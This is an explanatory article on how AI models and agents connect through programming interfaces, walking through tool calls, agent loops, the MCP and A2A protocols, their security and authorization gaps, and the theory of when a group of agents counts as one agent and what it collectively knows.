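# AI systems connected through programming interfaces: how they share information, how they behave as groups, and when a group counts as one agent

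## What does it mean to connect AI systems through programming interfaces?

An application programming interface, or API, is a published specification of the requests one program may send to another and the form of the replies. Weather services and payment firms have long offered APIs to other companies' software. Programs now also use APIs to reach large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and a model's output can in turn trigger requests to search engines, databases and other models. Some of these arrangements connect one model to a search engine, while others connect a great many AI systems with different owners, each acting on what the others produce. In the larger arrangements, it is not obvious how many systems there are, or whether someone who wants to predict, test or regulate them should examine the members or the group. The answers depend largely on what the systems send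 one another.

### One request and its reply

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a programmers' guide to the company's Claude models, contains about the simplest possible example of a program connecting to a model. The program sends the model's name, a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the answer, and a list containing one user message, "Hello, Claude". It receives a structured record containing an identifier, the text "Hello!", a code indicating that the model stopped because it had finished its turn, and a count of 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. The program can do this without any information about how the model works, and the only information the model receives about the program is what the request contains.

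The model normally keeps nothing after it sends a reply, and programmers call such an interface stateless. If the user writes again, the program has to send the whole earlier exchange along with the new message, or the model will respond as if the conversation had just begun. A model's context is the text and data available to it when it produces an output, and the surrounding software assembles that context anew for every call. Anthropic adds that the earlier replies in the exchange need not come from Claude, since the programmer can write them. The software therefore determines the model's past in a conversation, and may well include the output of other AI systems in it.

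OpenAI can now store a conversation so that a program can refer to it by an identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. This saves the program some work, but the model still has no memory of its own, so the stored text has to go into its context. OpenAI still bills for that text as input.

### From a model to an agent

A model that only returns text cannot look anything up. For that it needs a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and other software executes. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The program sends the model the question and a short English description of a tool, get_weather, with a note that the tool requires a location. In the example run in *Tool use with Claude*, the model's first reply contains the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco, CA".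 The program looks up the weather, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then reports 15 degrees Celsius and some cloud in a sentence. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The customer's software runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search.

An agent repeats that round trip until the job is done. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes the reader through the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

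1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request.
2. It queries the model.
3. If the response contains a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. If the response is a message for the user, the loop stops.

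One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each query carries everything that came before, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. InfoQ ran a task ten times and found that by the ninth turn, ordinary web requests carried nearly ten times as much data as a persistent connection on which the server keeps the earlier state. OpenAI has since moved most of Codex's traffic to such connections, and *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports agent loops 40% faster from this and related changes. Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which the agent works from afterwards.

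What a user calls "the agent" is thus several programs that exchange requests. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for the coordinating wrapper, but also counts the model provider and the tools as agents in the broader sense of independent actors. Different people may design, own and operate the parts, and none of these people directly determines what the whole does. Even the model can be replaced, because Codex works with any server that implements the same API. Yet hardly anyone hesitates to call Codex one agent, so having separate parts with separate owners is not enough on its own to stop a group from counting as one.

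### Services, agents and a long quarrel over a word

A service answers a single request, whereas an agent pursues a goal over several steps. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum conditions for an agent: it must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step planning, and keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. A model behind a stateless API doesn't meet the third condition. With a harness that keeps the record and runs the tools, the same model becomes part of a system that can meet all three, so on Bent's criteria the agent is the whole system. Hadley Wickham's *What is an agent?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from practice. Wickham observes that most agents have tools that read and tools that write, and that they alternate between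 looking, changing something and looking again.

The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent." In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some products another model does. A year later, in *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) still found no accepted definition. OpenAI emphasizes independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both papers can be right, because Willison claims agreement only among engineers who build with language models, while Lassiter and Bent survey a research literature that has used the word since the 1970s. The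 engineers' definition is more useful for connected systems: an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, usually a language model run in a loop with tools.

### The agent languages of the 1990s

The debate over how to connect agents, and the engineering to do it, predate language models. In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) argued that the internet's usual pattern, in which a client asks and a server answers, was too restrictive. It gave information services little opportunity to start an exchange, and some programs needed to act as both client and server. Their solution was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). The outer layer of a KQML message contains a marker, called the performative, that identifies the kind of act, such as a question or a subscription. Inside is the content, in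 any language the two agents share. One example message uses the performative "ask-one" to request the price of IBM stock from a stock server. It also names the query language and the ontology, which is the agreed vocabulary that defines "price". If the message used "subscribe" instead, the agent would receive updates as they occurred. Special agents called facilitators kept registries of which agents could answer which queries, and passed messages along.

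The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, produced a closely related language, FIPA-ACL (Agent Communication Language). A sample message in *FIPA Compliant Agents* places a bid of 150 in an auction. Only the message's performative, which states the type of communicative act, is compulsory. FIPA (2002) made its library of these acts a standard so that agents from different makers could work together.

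In the Open Agent Architecture, developed at the research institute SRI International, a central program did more of the work. Cheyer (1996), in *Multi-agent systems at SRI International's Artificial Intelligence Center*, describes this program, called a facilitator, which splits a request into parts and sends them to agents that have declared they can handle them. By then SRI had about fifteen prototypes, including a travel planner that took pen and voice input. SRI International's *How agents took computing to a new era* traces Siri back to this work through CALO, a military-funded assistant project.

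All these systems needed their agents to share a vocabulary in advance, which somebody had to write for each field. A language model can work from the plain English description of get_weather. Current standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for tools and Agent2Agent for communication between agents, can therefore express much of the meaning in ordinary prose. Connecting two systems now takes far less work than it did in 1994, though the result is presumably less exact.

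### Adding one more

The easier it is to connect programs, the more important it is to know when a connection is significant. In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, an early version of which appeared in 1997, Huhns and Singh gave up on defining agents and proposed a test instead. The test is to add a second agent of the same type to a system that contains a supposed agent. If the supposed agent really is one, the system should change substantively. A slowdown because two programs share a processor does not count. The programs must behave as if they recognise each other and adjust, but they need not communicate, and the observer need not see inside them.

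The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a network of sensing agents that track vehicles, passes the test because a new sensor helps confirm or eliminate the tracks that the others propose. HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding system whose specialist programs post hypotheses on a shared blackboard, also passes because adding another specialist changes what is posted. Mail-delivery programs and spreadsheets fail. Simple "agents" that fetch web documents also fail, because adding a second one only gives the user two copies of each document.

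In the more careful version, the tester compares two set-ups that are identical except for the extra program and watches the resources relevant to the problem. The program passes if one of these resources changes differently in the two set-ups and changes in the environment alone could not explain the difference. For two dissimilar programs, Huhns and Singh compare three set-ups, each program alone and then both together, and require each program to behave differently because of the other. They call this the symmetry thesis: if A is social because it interacts with B, then B is social too.

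The same language model can pass or fail the test depending on how its copies are connected. Two copies of Claude that answer separate customers have no effect on each other. If both run in loops with write access to one folder, each will read files that the other has changed and may plan differently as a result. This effect comes from shared state, meaning files, memory or records that several systems can read and write, and requires no change to the model.

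Two systems are connected when one can send the other a request and get a reply. They are integrated to the degree that what each does next depends on what the other has done, not counting mere interference such as competition for a processor. Integration does not settle whether a group counts as one agent, since people haggling in a room are integrated in this sense and nobody would call the room an agent.

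### Four test cases

Four arrangements cover many of the ways AI systems are connected through programming interfaces, and any criterion for counting a group as one agent should give a sensible answer for each.

**(a) A model calls a search service.** When the model's output contains a search request, the provider's server pauses the model, queries the service and adds the results to the model's context. The results change the model's answer, but the service handles the query like any other and its index doesn't change. The two are therefore connected, but they fail the test on a plain reading of the symmetry thesis.

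**(b) A lead agent works with sub-agents that share files.** A lead agent divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Suppose one company runs all of them to repair a large program, and they write code and notes into one folder. Adding a sub-agent changes what the others find in the folder, and all the agents' goals come from the same source.

**(c) Two companies' agents interact through a standard protocol.** A manufacturer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent. Each receives the other's messages but has no access to its model, memory or instructions. Huhns and Singh count negotiating agents among those that pass the test, and these two would adjust to each other at every offer while having opposing goals on price.

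**(d) Thousands of separately owned agents post on one site.** Moltbook, a site where language-model agents post and reply to one another, is a real example. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a thread there from 31 January 2026 about "Moltspeak", supposedly a language that six agents had designed while disputing whether it should exist. The account behind the thread, void_watcher, also told another agent that the agent's reply had made void_watcher reconsider its own post. A language model can write such a sentence without changing its behaviour, so the sentence alone doesn't show the adjustment that Huhns and Singh were looking for. The exchange will affect void_watcher's later posts only if its harness puts the exchange back into the model's context. *Autoreflection* recommends checking what an agent reports about its methods against the traces those methods leave in the record. On a site like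 this, with no common owner to ask, the public record may be all that an outsider has.

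## How do AI systems call tools and each other, step by step?

Suppose ten AI applications need to use the same twenty tools. If each application describes and calls tools in its own way, engineers may have to write 200 connectors, one for each pair. With a common standard they write 30 implementations, ten for the applications and twenty for the tools, and an eleventh application adds one piece of work instead of twenty. The saving is proportionally greater for agents that call one another, since twenty agents form 190 pairs but need only twenty implementations. Before the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, developers had to write new integration code whenever they paired agents from different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

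The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, does the same job for connections between AI applications and tools or data. The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit of both standards because it counts only connectors. The announcement of MCP's July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means settling who may do what. A shared message format does little to reduce that time.

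### One tool call under MCP

In MCP's vocabulary, a client is the part of an AI application that sends requests, and a server is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, contains an example with a weather service:

1. The client sends the server a request with the method name "tools/list". Like every MCP request, it includes the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports.
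2. The server returns its list. Here there is one tool, get_weather, with a short English description and a schema that requires a location. The reply also marks the list as fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, so the client need not fetch it again before then.
3. The client's software puts the description into the model's context. When a user's question calls for it, the model writes a tool call with the argument "New York".
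4. The client sends this call to the server under the method name "tools/call".
5. The server looks up the weather and returns 72°F and partly cloudy, along with a marker that the result is complete. The client adds the text to the model's context.

In Anthropic's get_weather example, the programmer who called the model also wrote the tool's description. Under MCP, the server supplies the description, so text written by a stranger enters the model's context and affects when the model uses the tool. The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations about its behavior unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

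Some errors are meant to go back to the model so that it can correct its request. For example, if the model tries to book a flight for a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with a message that gives today's date and explains that the flight date must be in the future. The model can then correct the date and try again. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, the server instead returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom do much about.

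Over the web, the client also copies the method and the tool's name into the request's headers, the lines that precede its body. A company's gateway can then route or block the call without reading the body. The server must reject any request whose headers and body don't match. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points out that the gateway could otherwise authorize one operation while the server carried out another.

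### Why MCP gave up sessions

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. It received an identifier, which it attached to every later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so either each client's requests had to go to the copy that had opened its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. The July version removes both the opening exchange and the identifier. The post that introduced the release candidate compares the two versions using a search for "otters", which used to take two requests and now takes one that any copy of the server can answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The difference matters to small developers too. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) describes a plugin that he had attempted about three times before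 and was happy to release only after sessions were removed.

Easier routing was only one reason to remove sessions. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, argues that a session never had an agreed meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, so anything a server stored under the session was gone by the next call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and used it for everything until they closed. Almost no client resumed an old session after a restart. A developer whose shopping server stored the basket under the session therefore couldn't know how long the basket would last or how many conversations would share it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a resulting hazard in which two conversations share state through one server and instructions in one influence the other. On Huhns and Singh's test, the agents in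 those conversations might well count as interacting, although nobody meant to connect them.

A session also allowed exactly one of each thing, such as one basket and one browser. Alexander imagines a lead agent whose sub-agents research products for a single order. The sub-agents should all fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser because they visit different sites at the same time. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, and if each has its own session, they fill separate baskets.

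The replacement is an explicit handle, an identifier that a tool returns. For example, the server's create_basket tool returns a string such as "bsk_a1b2c3". To add a pair of shoes, the model calls add_item with that string as an ordinary argument, and the server looks up the basket stored under it. The lead agent can create one basket and pass its identifier to every sub-agent, while each sub-agent creates its own browser. MCP has no special message for handles, since they are ordinary text in a tool's result. Linear, Notion, GitHub and Stripe already ran their servers this way, using identifiers such as issue numbers and page IDs.

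The most obvious weakness is that a language model now has to copy the identifier from one call to the next. It might garble the string, or lose it when the surrounding software condenses a long conversation, as Codex does. Alexander answers that models already copy file paths and commit hashes reliably, but the proposal gives no error rates. The reply about condensing is stronger, because a model that has lost its earlier tool results would also have lost its record of what was in a session's basket.

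Handles also appear in places where session identifiers did not, such as chat logs and the prompts of sub-agents. A server that authenticates its users should therefore check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket. A server without authentication has to rely on handles that expire and have at least 128 bits of randomness, so that they are too hard to guess. Session identifiers were not much safer, because the Python toolkit's session manager would accept a leaked one from any other authenticated user.

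Few MCP servers seem to have relied on sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90.0% had no reference to the session identifier in their application code, and only 2.5% stored application state under it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model classified the servers and the sample included no closed commercial ones.

### Questions from the server and jobs that take hours

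Sometimes a server needs more information from the user to finish a call. In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server had to keep a connection open so that it could send the client a question, as Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* explains. In the current method, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the request with a result of type "input_required". The result contains, for example, a form for the user's GitHub username, along with an encoded string, requestState, that holds whatever the server will need to resume. The client collects the username and sends the original call again with the username and the string. Any copy of the server can then continue the call.

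The client stores the server's working notes between the two attempts and could alter them, so the server must treat the returned string as though an attacker had written it. If the string affects what the caller is allowed to do, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check. The specification also recommends that the string include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. A client could still submit the same string twice before it expires, so a server that redeems vouchers, for example, must keep its own record of those it has redeemed. The database company Supabase plans to use these requests to confirm things such as the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

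A server may now ask a user questions only while it is handling a request from the client, so every prompt that reaches a user results from something the user or the user's agent started. This is a partial return to the pattern in which a client asks and a server answers, which Finin and colleagues found too restrictive in 1994. MCP is also phasing out "sampling", a feature that lets a server have the client's model write text for it, though it will work for at least another year. A client can still open a stream to receive notice of changes, and the project plans to add events that servers initiate.

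Other calls take a long time, for example because a person has to approve something. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension that lets the server answer such a call with a task identifier. The client then polls the server for the task's status, which can be working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. If the client crashes, it can restart and continue polling with the same identifier. It can also request cancellation, but the server is not required to stop.

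An ordinary call has no such protection. If the connection breaks in the middle of a reply, the client loses the request and must send it again as a new one, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026). A tool that charges a card or sends an email may then presumably run twice, unless its server guards against repeats.

### Where the state went

The basket's contents are still in the server's database. The identifier needed to retrieve them used to be in a header that the model never received, and is now a handle in the conversation transcript. Saving the transcript also saves the handle, so a user can reopen the conversation on another device and still reach the basket. The client, rather than the server, now keeps the notes on an unfinished request.

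As a result, the agents in a group can arrange what they share during the run. In test case (b), the lead agent can give two sub-agents access to the same state by writing an identifier into their instructions, or keep their state separate by leaving it out. These identifiers appear in the transcripts, unlike the earlier session identifiers, so an investigator can often use them to work out which agents could have affected one another through a server. The investigator still has to infer which strings are handles, because MCP does not mark them. This method also misses anything the agents share outside MCP, such as a common folder.

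### One delegated task under A2A

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026. A2A defines four objects: an Agent Card, a Message, a Task and an Artifact. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) follows them through an exchange in which one firm's planning agent delegates a driving route to another firm's agent.

The planner starts by fetching the vendor's Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed path on the vendor's website. The card contains the agent's name, its skills with sample requests, how callers can authenticate, and the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in order of preference. The planner uses the first address whose transport it supports. It then sends a Message with the text "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls".

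The vendor's agent can reply with a Message of its own, and for a cheap request that may be the end of the matter. For anything longer it opens a Task, with an identifier and a state that both sides can refer to. It may now call a map service or a traffic database, but A2A has no rules about that part. When the route is ready, the agent returns it as an Artifact and sets the Task to completed. Version 1.0 has nine task states:

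| State | What it means for the client |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The remote agent has the task, and the client waits. |
| Input required, authorization required | The task pauses until the client sends more information or credentials. |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task is over, and any further message to it produces an error. |
| Unspecified | A placeholder that the data format requires. |

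While it waits, the client can poll, hold a stream open, or register a web address where the remote agent posts updates. By default, the first call doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. This works when an answer takes five seconds, but Ghumare suspects it causes many of the timeouts developers see on longer jobs.

The pauses matter most for test case (c). A2A uses them to handle negotiation or approval in the middle of a job (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). A supplier's sales agent could pause a quotation until the manufacturer's purchasing agent sends a delivery date, then quote a price that depends on that date. A shared context identifier groups several such tasks into one conversation.

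In A2A, the agent that does the work keeps this record. A client that has lost its task identifiers can ask for a list of its tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of the same guide. MCP dropped the equivalent request from its Tasks extension because, without sessions, it could not safely limit the list to the right client's tasks.

### What a partner never sees

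The planner in Ghumare's example never finds out which model the vendor's agent runs on, what is in its memory, which tools it called or how it planned the route. An agent is opaque if its partners cannot access these things, and A2A assumes that every remote agent is opaque. A2A Protocol gives security and the protection of intellectual property as the reasons. Opacity also makes the standard easier to apply, since two firms can connect their agents without first agreeing on how the agents should work internally.

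The assumption separates A2A from MCP more clearly than the technical details do. In Ghumare's summary, MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, distinguish the two protocols by who decides what an answer means. They explain that an MCP server gives them rows of data to interpret, whereas an A2A agent also chooses which tables to join and how to define the metric. One program can use both protocols, and an A2A agent will often call MCP servers to do its work.

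An opaque agent may still volunteer information, such as the reasoning, tool calls and progress reports that Eon lists among the things an A2A agent can return. Its partner cannot independently check this information or the claims on the agent's Agent Card. Eon's assistant generates a tool description from each card, so how an agent describes its skills largely determines which questions it receives. Ghumare compares the sample requests on a card to product copy.

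A partner in test case (c) can observe only messages, states and results, and so cannot apply a criterion for collective agency that depends on a system's memory or plans. The partner can still use Huhns and Singh's test, which only requires comparing behavior with and without the other agent.

### What deployment exposed

Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers employees' questions from the company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A root agent chooses a specialist agent for each question. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, which can reach them with ordinary function calls. Three kinds of agent have to run elsewhere. The triage agent holds production credentials that Buzz should not have, the agent in charge of data definitions has a separate release schedule, and customers build their own agents, whose source code Eon will never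 see. The engineers say a private interface would have worked for the first two. They chose the A2A protocol because they can't write a private interface for customers' agents they don't yet know about.

Two things were missing. The first was a standard place for the identity of the person asking. At Eon the correct answer can depend on who is asking, because teams and regions may define "active customer" differently and people have different access rights. Without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as a generic service. Eon's engineers put the user's name in the context identifier, and the remote agent extracts it and reads the data with that user's permissions. This works only because Eon controls both the client and the remote agent. Version 1.0 discourages clients from inventing context identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them, so a client could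 not safely do this with an unfamiliar server.

The second and larger gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" is little use to a colleague who can't find out which data and which definition of success produced the number. Eon wrote an extension that sends this information with the answer. The problem presumably gets worse in a chain of agents, since each one passes on a figure it couldn't check.

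This account covers only one company, Eon, which still runs version 0.3 of the protocol, although the extension mechanism it relies on is the same in 1.0. Its engineers say they would choose A2A again. The organization that hosts A2A published the account, so the endorsement is unsurprising, but the complaints are more credible.

MCP has a similar gap. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explain in *The New MCP Roadmap* that its authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser. More and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for a user who isn't there, or that hand work to sub-agents, which should have less authority than their parent. According to the roadmap itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026), many servers in practice depend on pasted-in API keys and long-lived credentials. A sub-agent with its parent's key can do everything its parent can.

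The project plans to build a solution from existing web standards. One ties an access token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. Another lets a program exchange a token for one that can grant less access or show whom the program is acting for. API Evangelist (2026), an industry blog, approves of the decision to reuse existing standards. None of this is in the specification yet. The working group on agent identity was still forming in November 2026, the project has moved its next release from December to 30 March 2027, and it describes the roadmap as current thinking that may change. Until something like this is available, a server that receives a request from a sub-agent often can't tell who authorized the request. This affects legal responsibility as well as security.

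### How much use the standards get

In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and counts more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. They are an even looser measure of the new version's use, because software built with the latest TypeScript kit speaks the 2025 protocol unless a developer opts in to the July one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A more informative figure comes from Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb, who says in the release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of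 the interactive queries the company handles each month.

The evidence that companies use A2A is thinner. Ghumare reported roughly 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and support from more than 150 organizations in August 2026, and the large cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it in. Yet Rijo found in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both can be true because a company can endorse a standard, or offer it to customers, without running its own agents on it. Version differences also make A2A somewhat harder to use. The JavaScript kit for A2A reached version 1.0 in July, four months after the specification did, and servers treat a request without a version header as coming from a client that uses the old version.

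*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several rival proposals: AGNTCY, which came from Cisco and deals with agent discovery and identity, the Agent Network Protocol, and a proposal to take agents' traffic off HTTP, the web's usual transport. The newest rival is Agentic Resource Discovery, whose specification has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. It deals with how agents find services, which A2A only partly covers. A2A fixes the location of a card on a website but defines no standard way to search a registry of cards. Branscombe observes that whoever controls discovery can influence which services get found, and David Mooter of the research firm Forrester calls the present situation a "land grab". Some consolidation has begun, with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which Branscombe still lists separately, merging into A2A in August 2025.

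A more basic doubt is whether agents need special protocols at all. Willison recalls that interest in MCP was high for much of 2025, then fell once it became clear that an agent with a terminal and curl, a standard command for sending web requests, could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. Such an agent can read a service's ordinary API documentation and write the request itself. By July 2026 Willison had partly returned to MCP, because giving an agent a terminal with internet access is dangerous and only a strong model can use one well. MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and simple enough for a small model on a laptop to use.

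The first of these reasons seems likely to outlast the second, because small models keep improving but a company will still want a list of what its agents may do. Eon's experience suggests that plain APIs have a similar limit between agents. It suggests that a private interface is enough for partners who can discuss it, but a standard becomes worthwhile when new partners arrive without warning.

### The foundation and the December letter

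The Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. It launched in December 2025 and also hosts the instruction-file format AGENTS.md and several other projects. A2A joined in August 2026. By October, the foundation had 305 member organizations, including Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, says members are asking how agents authenticate, how to verify their actions, and who is accountable for them. Eon and the MCP roadmap describe much the same gaps.

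Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter dated 7 December 2026, commits OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and Nvidia to standards that let customers use the same information with different AI tools and take it with them when they change agents. The letter's examples include a knowledge base that many agents draw on, instructions and skills that any agent can reuse, and documents that one agent creates and another continues. The companies will adopt and extend suitable existing standards and jointly develop any that are missing.

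The letter names MCP and AGENTS.md among the foundations but not A2A, and it sets no timetable. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the four collaborators. The headline of PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) is broader than the commitment, because the letter exempts conversation histories, memories, personalization and "other internal states", which may reasonably stay private within an agent or platform. Some of this is justified, because a conversation history can contain things a user would not want every new agent to read. But the letter defines context as including a person's habits and preferences, and much of that ends up in an agent's memories. Under the letter's terms, a marketing team that switches agents could bring its style guide and still lose everything the old agent had learned about how the team applies it.

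## What does sharing information let connected systems do?

Suppose two agents each hold the result of a separate fair coin toss, recorded as a 0 or a 1, and someone asks them whether the two bits differ. Each bit alone contains no information about the answer, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it. If one agent sends its bit to the other, the receiver can work out the answer and send it back in a second one-bit message.

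Together, the agents had enough information to work out the answer from the start, but neither agent's information alone revealed anything about it. Researchers call this kind of information synergy, and a later section explains how it is measured. A message makes the information usable only if it has the right content. Chu and Shen (2026) use nearly the same example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent has a customer's order for a connector, another has the delivery record, and there are two equally likely types of connector. The agents can find out whether the delivery matches the order by telling each other which type is in their records. If they instead share only their honest estimates of the chance of a match, each sends "50%" whichever type it has seen, so neither learns anything.

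Estimates are enough when the agents' private observations err independently. Suppose three agents each have an instrument that gives the right reading about a machine 70% of the time, and all three can also see the result of a shared inspection. The log-odds of a fault, given everything the n agents have, are then

(sum of the agents' log-odds) − (n − 1) × (log-odds from the shared evidence alone).

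The formula subtracts the second term because every agent has already counted the shared evidence. Suppose an inspection that is right 75% of the time finds a fault, and all three instruments also indicate one. If the chance of a fault was 50% beforehand, the inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and each agent's own reading raises them to 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, the same odds that one agent with all the evidence would reach.

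Chu and Shen had language models report such estimates. On the instrument task, the formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings with both of the Qwen models they used. When they made the connector task harder by adding capacity and temperature requirements, the formula got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60. This is a limitation for opaque agents, whose partners cannot see their memory or plans. Such an agent may return only a conclusion and a confidence level. If the evidence combines the way the coin tosses do, even a perfectly accurate confidence level can't replace the missing facts.

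### What it means for a group to know something

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes several senses in which a group can know a fact. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything the members know could deduce it. The two agents with the coin tosses have distributed knowledge of the answer before either sends anything. After one message, one of them knows the answer, and after the reply both do. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

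What a group can do can depend on what its members know about each other's knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that he or she is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Without the announcement, neither could have worked it out, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew there was a muddy child. Telling each child the same thing secretly would not have helped.

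A public post can therefore do something that identical private messages cannot. On a site like Moltbook (test case (d)), this works only if the agents can expect each other to have the post in context.

### Why the generals never attack

The coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978, shows how hard common knowledge is to create. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

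General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. That arrives too, but B doesn't know it did, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds at most one more level of "everyone knows that", and the generals need infinitely many levels.

To prove this, suppose some procedure works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals can attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the message never came. Fewer messages would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. The number can't be zero, because B would then have no reason to attack. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general theorem that,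 where delivery isn't guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

A program that sends a request over the internet and gets no reply is in General A's position, since it can't tell whether the request or the reply went missing. In test case (c), suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent should each commit to an order only if the other does. No exchange of confirmations over an unreliable connection can guarantee that both commit at the same moment or not at all. Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that real systems can reach, such as those that let everyone act within a fixed time of each other, or at least act eventually. Ordinary commerce relies on something similar when a supplier holds an offer open until noon and accepts that, until then, only the supplier is committed.

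If several processors share one memory and everything they know is in it, all the levels coincide, and whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. The shared folder in test case (b) works this way only if all the agents read it and can rely on the others to do so, because a file that an agent hasn't opened isn't in its context.

### What a message is worth

Messages cost time and money, and they take up space in the receiver's context, so a designer has to decide which ones to send. Team theory, which the economists Marschak and Radner (1958), in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, helped to develop, gives a rule for this. A team in this sense is a group whose members have the same payoff but different information. Each member follows a rule that turns its information into an action. Let V be the highest expected payoff the team can reach with any set of rules, given who has which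 information. If V₀ is that payoff without a message, V₁ the payoff with it, and c its cost, then the message is worth

V₁ − V₀ − c.

If the team with the coin tosses earns $1 for a right answer, it can expect to earn 50 cents without communicating and $1 if one agent sends its bit to the agent that answers. The message is therefore worth sending if it costs less than 50 cents. The estimate "50%" has no value because it does not change V. Any other message that would not change what anyone does also has no value, however much information it contains.

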